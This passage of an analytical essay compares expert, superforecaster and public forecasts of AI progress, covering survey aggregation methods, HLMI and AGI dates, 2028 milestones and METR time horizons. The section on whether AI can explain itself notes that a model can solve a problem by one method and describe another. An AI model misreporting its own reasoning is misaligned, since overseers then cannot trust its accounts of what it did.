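The raw answers about HLMI suggest that using the median instead of averaging the curves makes the 50% date about three to six years later. Among people asked for years, the date was 17 years away with averaged curves and 20 with the median answer. Among people asked for probabilities, it was 34 years away with averaged curves, while the median respondent reached 50% at 40. Most of the 26-year shift therefore probably comes from merging the two questions.

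The median has a larger effect on the spread of the forecast. For every milestone that Adamczewski plotted, the median curve started below the mean curve and later rose above it. A few respondents who expect a milestone very soon raise the mean in the early years, and a few who think it may never come lower the mean in the later years. The median does not depend on how extreme either group's answers are. In his merged forecast, the 20% and 80% dates are 55 years apart, compared with 79 years in the older forecast for tasks.

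He favors merging because he thinks the two questions describe nearly the same event and readers will remember only one number anyway. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks. He adds that Grace and colleagues already merge answers from people asked for years with answers from people asked for probabilities, although those two groups also disagree by many years.

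The argument about selective quotation is persuasive. But if the preliminary questions about surgeons and truck drivers changed how people thought about full automation, one of the two original dates is probably closer than the merged date to what a careful respondent would say. He also recommends dropping the single year and reporting that experts give a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, so that nobody mistakes the midpoint for a prediction. This avoids some of the problem with merging.

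### Should better forecasters count for more?

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known formal scheme for performance weighting, the classical model. An analyst first asks every expert calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible values into four ranges. If she judges her uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above her highest.

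Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck. The analyst gets it by comparing this quantity with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom:

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in range i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. With 20 questions, an expert whose true answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the four ranges gets a perfect score of 1. An expert with 3, 7, 7 and 3 scores about 0.10, because six true answers fell in the outer ranges instead of two. An expert with 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001.

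Cooke multiplies this calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't gain weight just by giving ranges too wide to miss. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst then averages the remaining experts' distributions, weighted by their combined scores.

Luck heavily affects such weights when there are few questions. By definition, one in ten perfectly calibrated experts would score 0.10 or worse and lose at least nine tenths of the weight they deserved. Simpler scores have the same problem. If one forecaster calls yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and another 60%, the weaker one has about a 40% chance of matching or beating the stronger one over ten independent questions.

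Forecasting questions about AI aren't independent of each other. If models improve faster than expected in a given year, everyone who forecasts high does well on most of the benchmark questions. Twenty questions may then amount to only a few independent tests, and weights based on them would mostly reward people for having been optimistic in a year of fast progress.

Whenever experts disagree, the simple mean of their forecasts also has a lower squared penalty than the experts do on average. This holds for any outcome, and nobody has to work out in advance which expert is best. The mean's penalty equals the experts' average penalty minus the variance of their forecasts. If the event in the five-expert example happens, the average penalty is 0.41 and the variance is 0.09, so the mean's penalty is 0.32.

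One argument for unequal weights is that forecasting skill can last. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical tournaments. Equal weights waste information by ignoring such large, lasting differences in skill. They also aren't fully neutral, because they give influence to whichever groups happened to reply.

The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that weighting AI forecasters by past accuracy would change the combined forecast much. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on questions about 2025, so weights based on those scores would leave the balance between the two groups roughly unchanged. Murphy and colleagues compared the past accuracy of LEAP's public participants with their forecasts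 about AI and found only weak correlations, between −0.2 and 0.27. Less accurate participants tended to expect faster progress on questions such as drug discovery and self-driving taxis, but more accurate participants tended to expect more investment in AI.

Equal weights are therefore the better default for now. As more questions resolve, an analyst could shift partly towards accuracy weights. Going halfway in the five-expert example would give about 53%, between the equal-weight mean of 43% and the accuracy-weighted mean of 62%.

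### What the surveys do

Grace and colleagues give every respondent's curve the same weight. LEAP weights its experts to correct for who responded, not to reflect how accurate their past forecasts were.

The method is raking, which pollsters commonly use. Every respondent starts with a weight of one. If 28% of respondents have ties to effective altruism but only 14% of invitees do, the analyst halves the weight of each respondent with such ties and raises everyone else's by about a fifth. The analyst then adjusts for another characteristic, such as working at a leading AI lab. Lab employees are underrepresented among respondents, so their weights rise. This may disturb the first adjustment, so the analyst repeats the adjustments for each characteristic until the weights stop changing.

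Murphy and colleagues use raking, which adjusts respondents' weights to bring the sample closer to target shares for experience, age, gender, continent, education, ties to effective altruism and employment at a leading lab. They also give computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists a quarter of the total weight each. Without this equal split, policy specialists would have had 34% of the weight and industry staff 20%. In the first wave, weighting raised the share of lab employees from 8% to 16%, short of the 18% target.

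For the public sample, the weighting targets come from US population figures for age, gender, race and ethnicity, household income and education, and from polling data for party identification. Weighting makes the sample resemble the country on those characteristics, but it doesn't adjust for how diligent respondents are. The superforecasters are not reweighted. Reporting their forecasts separately is a cruder form of performance weighting, because readers can see the views of people with good forecasting records and decide how much those records should count for AI.

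LEAP's headline figures are mostly medians, but Murphy and colleagues use averages for questions on which panellists divide 100% among several scenarios, because the medians of such answers may not add up to 100%. For example, if three people answer 70/20/10, 10/70/20 and 20/10/70, the median for each scenario is 20%, and the medians total only 60%. For the rapid scenario in the first wave, the average was 23% and the median 20%.

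### Uncertainty and disagreement

A combined forecast can be wide because each expert is unsure, or because the experts are each confident but disagree with one another. The law of total variance splits the combined variance into these two parts.

Give expert i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to one, and let her forecast have mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². Pick an expert at random according to the weights, then pick an outcome Y from her forecast. Repeating this many times produces the pooled distribution, whose mean is μ = Σ wᵢμᵢ. For any one expert,

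Y − μ = (Y − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − μ)

Square both sides and average over her forecast. The cross term is 2(μᵢ − μ) times the average of Y − μᵢ, which is zero, so σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μ)² remains. Averaging that over all the experts gives

total variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum is the average uncertainty within experts, and the second is the disagreement between them.

For example, two equally weighted experts forecast the share of work hours in which people will use AI. One has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 6 points, and the other a mean of 26% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Their uncertainty, measured as the average of their variances, is (36 + 100)/2 = 68. The pooled mean is 18%, and each expert is 8 points away from it, so their disagreement is 8² = 64. The total variance is 132, of which 52% is uncertainty and 48% is disagreement.

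LEAP's actual figures are close to this. Across all the questions that let experts express their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to uncertainty within experts and 51% to disagreement between them. When the two parts are equal, the pooled distribution has about 1.4 times the standard deviation of a typical expert's own forecast. Someone who consults only one expert will therefore usually get too narrow a range, even if that expert is frank about her doubts.

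The balance between each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement among experts also changes with the forecast date. For the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, a measure of adoption, the pooled standard deviation rises from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030. Over the same period, the share of the variance due to experts' own uncertainty falls from 65% to 53%. Experts are less sure about later years, but their disagreement grows faster than their uncertainty. Among members of the public, disagreement accounts for most of the variance, and each person's own uncertainty accounts for only 37%.

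These shares are estimates, because LEAP panellists give only three percentiles. Murphy and colleagues fit a beta distribution to the answers when the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, and a gamma distribution when it has only one. The tails below the 25th percentile and above the 75th are extrapolated, and variance is very sensitive to them. Murphy and colleagues also caution that a pooled distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast, since mixing well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one.

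Some of the measured disagreement may come from how questions are asked and understood rather than from different views about AI. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school classrooms after finding that forecasters had read it in opposite ways. In ESPAI, asking for years produced different forecasts than asking for probabilities, which also adds to the apparent spread of opinion.

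### When opinion splits into camps

The variance split doesn't show whether opinions are spread evenly or gathered at two extremes. When Adamczewski plotted respondents' probabilities of full automation of labour by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large group near zero and another near 100%. The answers about HLMI were skewed but never divided so sharply.

A median is a poor summary of a divided group. If 51 of 100 experts answer 5% and 49 answer 95%, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 switch to 95%, the median jumps to 95%. The mean is steadier, moving only from 49% to 51%, but no expert believes anything close to it. Readers need to see both camps' forecasts because neither average represents them well.

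The error band around the published ESPAI curve shows how precisely Grace and colleagues measured the average. With thousands of respondents, that band is narrow however much they disagree. To show the disagreement, Adamczewski instead shades the range that covers the middle half of respondents. For automation by 2048, that range runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. A band covering 95% of respondents would fill almost the entire chart.

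A median forecast can hide wide disagreement, as it did in LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. In 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027. The most confident tenth gave at least 44%. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this alone doesn't make the median a bad forecast, but readers who saw only the median would not have known that some experts thought success much more likely.

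## What do surveys of AI researchers expect by 2028?

AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 collectively put the chance that machines would be able to do every human task by the end of 2028 at between 10% and 20%. But they thought that by 2028 AI would more likely than not be able to build a payment website from a specification and fine-tune a language model on its own.

The first figure is a range because it comes from forecasts for years on either side of 2028. The chance of HLMI reaches 10% in 2027 in Grace and colleagues' combined forecast and 20% in 2031 in Adamczewski's rerun of their method. The chance for 2028 lies between the two, probably nearer to 10%. HLMI is harder to achieve than AGI under most definitions because "every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house.

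### The HLMI date from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has kept the HLMI question almost unchanged since 2016, so the rounds of ESPAI show how researchers' beliefs have moved.

| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 |

The 50% date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, which means researchers saw about as much progress as they had expected. If they had kept thinking of HLMI as 45 years away, the 2022 date would have been 2067. Of 18 particular tasks from the 2016 survey, however, Grace and colleagues found that 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. Another group surveyed researchers in 2019 but reworded the definition of HLMI, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so its results can't fill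 the six-year gap.

The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving moved from 2025 to 2029, then back to 2027. HLMI did not arrive by 2025, but this is only weak evidence against the 2016 forecast, since respondents had considered that outcome 90% likely.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title ends "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". So in 2024 researchers probably already expected a date earlier than 2047, which people still quote as their forecast.

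Researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Only 10% answered "a lot", and 44% "not much". Yet on the closely related question about jobs, the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60% for the same year, so many of those who thought their view was typical must have been wrong.

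### Why the date moved 13 years in 2023

In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google released Bard, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. These releases are the obvious explanation for the shift, but other explanations need to be ruled out first.

The wording of the question didn't change, and the broader sample made little difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues trimmed the most extreme answers and found that, among respondents who gave years, the average expected wait for HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022 (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). Researchers' reports of acceleration in their own areas had not risen sharply either. In 2023, 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their area than in the first, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in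 2016.

The forecasts for individual tasks support the obvious explanation. The same comparison shows how far each task moved:

| Task | Change in the 50% forecast, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 6.1 years sooner |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 years sooner |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 2.7 years sooner |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 0.7 years sooner |
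| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 0.1 years later |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 0.4 years later |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 3.5 years later |

Researchers moved their forecasts earlier most for writing and answering questions, which they had just seen chatbots do. Their forecasts for robotics and mathematics hardly changed, although they also expected a robot to beat the fastest human runners 3.5 years sooner than before. With so many tasks, a few large changes will be due to chance.

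But this makes the 13-year shift harder to justify. HLMI requires machines that can do every task, so its date should depend on the tasks expected to be automated last. In 2023 these included proving publishable theorems and solving famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and the forecast for theorems did not change. Across all 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the average date moved one year earlier, and 11 of the tasks moved later. Respondents who based their HLMI date on their task forecasts would have changed it by much less than 13 years.

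Respondents had seen a single system do many things its makers had not specifically trained it for. They may have concluded that general ability was closer, probably without working out what this implied for tasks such as doing laundry or proving theorems. Or they may have expected AI to help with AI research, which would bring every later milestone forward. The forecast for automating an AI researcher's job moved about 22 years earlier, more than any other forecast for a named task or job. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither is a careful forecast, and the size of the shift is better evidence that respondents were surprised than that they had made a new estimate.

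### The milestones for 2028

Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could, in less than a year, build a system to do it if the lab chose to. A milestone can therefore count as met even if nobody has reached it. This is useful for tasks that labs have no commercial reason to attempt, but it makes some forecasts hard to prove wrong.

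Three of the tasks that researchers gave at least a 50% chance by 2028 became the survey's best-known short-term forecasts.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment website | Build a site that takes payments from a set of specifications, including the front end, the back end and secure payment integration, with no further human input | Met |
| Fine-tuning | Download an existing open-source language model and train it further, from a one-sentence instruction, so that it scores better on a benchmark chosen in advance | Met |
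| Imitation song | Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift | Probably feasible, but harder to confirm |

The first two verdicts follow from what frontier systems can now do. They finish well-specified software tasks that take a person about a week, and a competent developer can build a basic payment site in less time, especially if an outside payment company handles the card details. "Secure" is the only debatable word in the description, because a site can pass every functional test and still have a vulnerability, and the wording doesn't specify who would check. Fine-tuning is easier still because the tools are public, the job takes hours rather than weeks, and any improvement on the chosen benchmark is enough.

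The song must fool people with experienced ears who are comparing it with one particular artist's work, not just casual listeners. A fair trial would play them a mix of unreleased songs by the artist and AI imitations. Record companies have little reason to supply the songs, and AI companies have legal reasons not to make the imitations. But under the survey's definition, the task is feasible if a well-funded lab could do it within a year, and it would be surprising if none could.

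An event with even odds of happening by 2028 has a fair chance of happening by 2026, so the early arrival of these milestones doesn't show that the forecasts were bad.

The researchers' longer forecasts are more doubtful. They expected 33 of the 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years, or by 2033. The other six were:

- working out the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years)
- replicating a machine-learning paper (12 years)
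- wiring a new house (17 years)
- carrying out a machine-learning study and writing a paper good enough for a leading conference (19 years)
- routinely proving publishable theorems (22 years)
- solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27 years, which already looks far too long)

The forecast for a machine-learning study doesn't fit well with the one for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model is often one step in such a study, yet researchers expected the whole study to become feasible around 2042, at least 14 years later. METR's time horizon gives a rough estimate of how long the gap should be. If fine-tuning takes a person eight hours and a study takes four months, or about 670 hours, the time horizon has to double 6.4 times to get from one to the other. That would take less than four years even at the older pace of seven months per doubling. Four years may be too short, because a study also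 requires judgement about which experiments are worth running, and AI systems are weaker at that than at well-specified coding. But their judgement would have to improve very slowly to account for the other ten years.

### Will AI be able to explain itself?

One of the 2023 survey questions about 2028 asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice. Grace and colleagues defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way people could understand, whether or not the decision was right.

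Most of the 912 respondents doubted that AI would explain itself this well by 2028. Of them, 26% put the chance below 10%, and another 35% put it between 10% and 40%. Only 20% gave it better than even odds.

This forecast still looks right with two years to go. Current models can explain their answers, and many write out long chains of reasoning first, but developers have no dependable way to check that this text describes how the model produced the answer. A model can solve a problem by one method and describe another. Greater capability doesn't obviously fix this, so the researchers could expect AI to write good software by 2028 without contradicting their expectation that its explanations would remain unreliable.

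Respondents were more hopeful about 2043. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that at least some leading systems would by then be trustworthy in explaining their actions. The extra 15 years do not fully explain the difference, because "at least some" systems is an easier standard than "typical" ones.

### Doubts about scaling

The best-known recent sceptical survey result comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the scientific society that runs one of the conferences ESPAI draws on. For the 2025 report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, the society asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, and 76% thought scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to do so.

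The question gave no date and wasn't about whether AI progress will soon stall, so the answers aren't predictions that it will. Someone who thinks today's methods will never produce AGI could still expect them to produce, by 2028, a system that runs month-long software projects.

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), researchers as a group gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) less than a 20% chance of arriving by 2028, but they expected AI to reach several demanding milestones by then.

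The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. Scaling usually means training larger models on more data with more computing power. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts four drivers of recent progress: initial training on huge amounts of data; reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success; longer thinking before each answer; and software that lets a model work as an agent. A respondent who took "scaling" to mean only the first could strongly doubt it and still expect the other three to produce large advances in AI. If scaling stops working, AI companies will also spend their money on other methods, which a forecast about scaling alone doesn't cover.

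In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much slower the previous decade's progress would have been with half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, funding, training data, and new algorithms. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and less researcher effort or fewer new algorithms the least, but that all five had contributed substantially. An unusual number answered 0% or 100%, so some had probably misunderstood the question, and the ranking is less reliable than the finding that no single input dominates.

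The AAAI result is useful evidence that, in early 2025, most AI researchers did not believe bigger models and more chips would be enough to reach AGI.

### Newer evidence

All of these forecasts predate most of the results of 2025 and 2026. The respondents in 2023 had used GPT-4, but they had not seen AI agents finish a week of software work or help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz reports Claude did in November 2026. Many would presumably give different answers today. As a rough indication of how different, Grace and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025, although Metaculus uses another definition and its forecasters are mostly not AI researchers.

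Newer surveys of researchers tend to ask about attitudes. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. It says the answers are valuable for showing how researchers perceive risk now, not as predictions.

More than half of the AI researchers questioned in an autumn 2026 survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2023, when AI Impacts asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. Both questions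 were also about what researchers want, and they could want a slowdown because they expect faster progress or because they have become more worried about the same progress.

People inside AI companies do give dated forecasts, and they expect much faster progress. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff for *The AI expectations gap* and found that 91% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among US adults, 39% expect the Nobel-level discovery, and only 5% of US workers expect AI to be able to do that much of their job. Anthropic's staff use the newest models every day, which is a good reason to listen to them, but they also chose to work at a company whose business depends on rapid progress, and not all of them are researchers.

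Industry researchers were underrepresented in ESPAI, which may have affected its forecasts. Seniority seems to matter little, since neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on respondents' HLMI dates, but where people work may matter more. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs. If they also differ in this way about ordinary progress, a survey with a proportionate number of industry researchers would have produced earlier dates.

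Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the best systems for coding and research for internal use. If that happens, academics answering a survey in 2028 could be judging AI progress by models well behind the best ones.

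## What do expert panels and superforecasters expect by 2028 and 2030?

The LEAP panel answered more recently than the AI researchers in ESPAI, so its members had seen more of what AI agents can do. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the panel's eighth wave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Experts and superforecasters both expected AGI around the middle of the century.

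The institute had run two more waves by early July, mostly asking the panel what would happen if AI progress up to 2030 turned out slow or rapid. Neither wave produced new dates for AI capabilities, so the eighth wave remains the best guide to the panel's views on them.

### Eight-hour tasks at 80% success

The question about software tasks uses METR's time horizon at the stricter 80% success rate. When the survey opened, the best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most panellists had presumably answered by then, so their starting point was too low, at about half the new figure.

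Going from 3.1 hours to eight requires log₂(8/3.1), or 1.37, doublings. At four months per doubling, the pace Newsroom America reports for METR's original chart, that would take 5.5 months, until late October 2026. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take 9.6 months, until late February 2027. Even the later date is about a year before the superforecasters' date and about three years before the experts'.

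The experts' date is also hard to reconcile with their forecast for the end of 2026, when their median was a horizon of 3.4 hours. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months means doubling every seven months, as in the older trend. After that, reaching eight hours by the middle of 2030 means doubling only every 34 months, about a fifth as fast. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, to about 15 months per doubling, and the public's imply a near halt, at more than seven years per doubling.

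These are medians of separate questions, so no single panellist need hold both views. Many people probably answered each question without working out what it implied for the other. Some may have expected a real slowdown, though it would be odd for three groups to expect a sharp break at the end of 2026. Others may have doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon.

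METR's results from 20 November suggest that AI has probably reached the threshold, but the margin is too thin to be certain. According to the report that Faisal relays, models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's headline horizons use a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon would be eight hours if it is a fifth as long, which is what METR's logistic curve gives when b is 0.6. Projecting forward from May gives a similar answer. A horizon of 3.1 hours in May would grow to 10.6 hours by 20 November if it doubled every 3.6 months, but only to 5.8 hours if it doubled every seven months.

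Measurement error matters a lot here because eight hours is only 2.6 times May's figure, and a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler also found that METR's horizons rise by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounts for people's failed attempts, which would put May's figure at 4 to 4.6 hours. METR also changed its tasks between May and November. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an earlier change of this kind that slightly altered the quantity being estimated, so figures from different suites aren't strictly comparable.

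METR has also struggled to find tasks that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) reported running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability from these tasks, though the results looked roughly in line with the trend. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had chosen poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

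An AI that passes eight hours on METR's tasks may still be unable to take over a programmer's working day. Naam calculated a 33-fold gap between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal figure. If that gap applies here, eight hours on the benchmark corresponds to about 15 minutes of OpenAI's own research work. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Experts who answered 2030 because they had ordinary software jobs in mind could still be right about those jobs.

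### What would count as AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires far more than completing long software tasks. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least nine in ten of the useful non-physical tasks in that professional's job. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

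The hardest requirement is success in every occupation. A system that outperformed nine in ten lawyers, accountants and programmers but only half of all diplomats would not qualify. The standard is more lenient within each occupation, where the system can fall short on a tenth of the tasks. It is also fixed at 2025 performance, so it won't rise as professionals get better with AI's help.

If a professional's work costs $80 an hour, the cost limit allows the equivalent AI work to cost up to $400, so a system could count as AGI while most employers still found it cheaper to hire people. The system must also be commercially available, so a model that a company kept for its own researchers would not count, however capable it was.

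The best current systems are far from meeting this definition. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The test covered only one small employer, while the definition covers every office occupation and requires performance at the 90th percentile.

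The institute also asked whether and when most of LEAP's panellists will agree that such a system exists, rather than when it will exist. This gives the forecasters something to predict even if nobody ever runs the full comparison, but it adds whatever time the panel would take to be persuaded. For distant dates such as 2050, forecasters have to imagine what the panel would say, because the Forecasting Research Institute set LEAP up as a three-year project and will probably no longer be polling the panel by then.

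### Why even odds come later than 2050

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, the experts' median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance. The median superforecaster also thought agreement before 2100 was 80% likely, and gave a median date of 2047.

An expert holding exactly those median views would work out her unconditional chance of AGI by year T like this:

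P(AGI by T) = 0.8 × P(AGI by T, if it comes before 2100)

The left side reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so with linear interpolation the date is halfway between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057.

| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
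| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Interpolating in a straight line probably puts the date slightly too late. The cumulative probability takes 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and 15 years to rise from 50% to 75%, so the curve is flattening, and more of the second rise should happen in the early part of those 15 years.

Multiplying the medians is a bigger approximation, because the expert with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%. If it does come by then, they put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 50%, 20% and 90%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 25%, 16% and 86%, and the median of those is 25%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

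The chances of AGI by 2028 and 2030 are small. A straight line from zero in 2026 to 20% in 2039 gives about 3% by 2028 and 6% by 2030, though this is a crude estimate because the true curve could bend either way before 2039. In the first wave, the average expert predicted that the rapid scenario would get 23% of votes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises that scenario as AI that can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. This is harder than AGI as the institute defines it, so it should be less likely by 2030. The 23% is instead well above the 6% estimated for AGI, which is one more reason not to read it as a probability.

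There is a similar mismatch with ESPAI. HLMI is harder to achieve than AGI because it includes physical work and must cost less than human workers, so a consistent forecaster would normally expect AGI first. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI even odds by 2047, ten years before the LEAP experts' unconditional date for AGI. ESPAI told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which would make its date a little earlier, while the vote makes LEAP's later. The two projects also surveyed different people, and LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists. None of this shows which date is better, but 2047 and 2050 are answers to very different questions, so their closeness doesn't mean the two surveys agree.

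### How the same people changed their minds

Panellists forecast how important AI will be by 2040 in the first wave, in summer 2025, and again in the eighth wave, about nine months later. Both times they used forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans.

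Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 answered both times. That is a large part of the panel, since LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, along with 1,022 members of the public.

| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level, and by 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century". The share of experts who thought Level 8 was most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

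The averages hide changes in both directions. Over nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one, while 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

The average rise is still informative. A forecaster who expects to raise her estimate next year should raise it now, so in a well-calibrated group the upward and downward revisions should roughly cancel out over time. When experts and superforecasters both move up, the most likely reason is that AI advanced more in those months than they had expected. They could also have been influenced by each other's published forecasts, which would help explain why the superforecasters moved towards the experts, but not why the experts moved up as well.

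By spring 2026 the average expert gave a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040 (35% for Level 8, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10). Superforecasters gave a total of about 66%. These are forecasts of AI's effect on society, so panellists could have raised them because they expected more capable systems or because they saw people adopting existing ones faster.

### If progress is slow or rapid

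The Forecasting Research Institute's ninth survey wave, on AI's risks, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and its tenth, on AI's benefits, ran from 16 June to 7 July. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave. For many questions, the institute described a slow and a rapid path for AI up to 2030 and asked what would follow from each. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers.

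| Median expert's forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

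The panel expected cybercrime losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Progress after 2026 can't affect that year's losses, so panellists must have reasoned that if progress up to 2030 turns out to be rapid, AI is probably already improving quickly and criminals are already using it. Some of the difference between the columns in later years will reflect the same kind of inference rather than the effect of rapid progress itself.

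In the tenth wave, experts also forecast how much users would value AI, measured by the payment a person would need to give it up for a month. The median expert put the average for American chatbot users at about $450 in 2026, and at $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. These amounts are not forecasts of revenue, since users can value a product at far more than they pay for it. In experiments from 2019, for example, people needed about $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, though almost nobody pays for one. The institute warns against comparing that figure directly with the chatbot forecasts because the methods differed.

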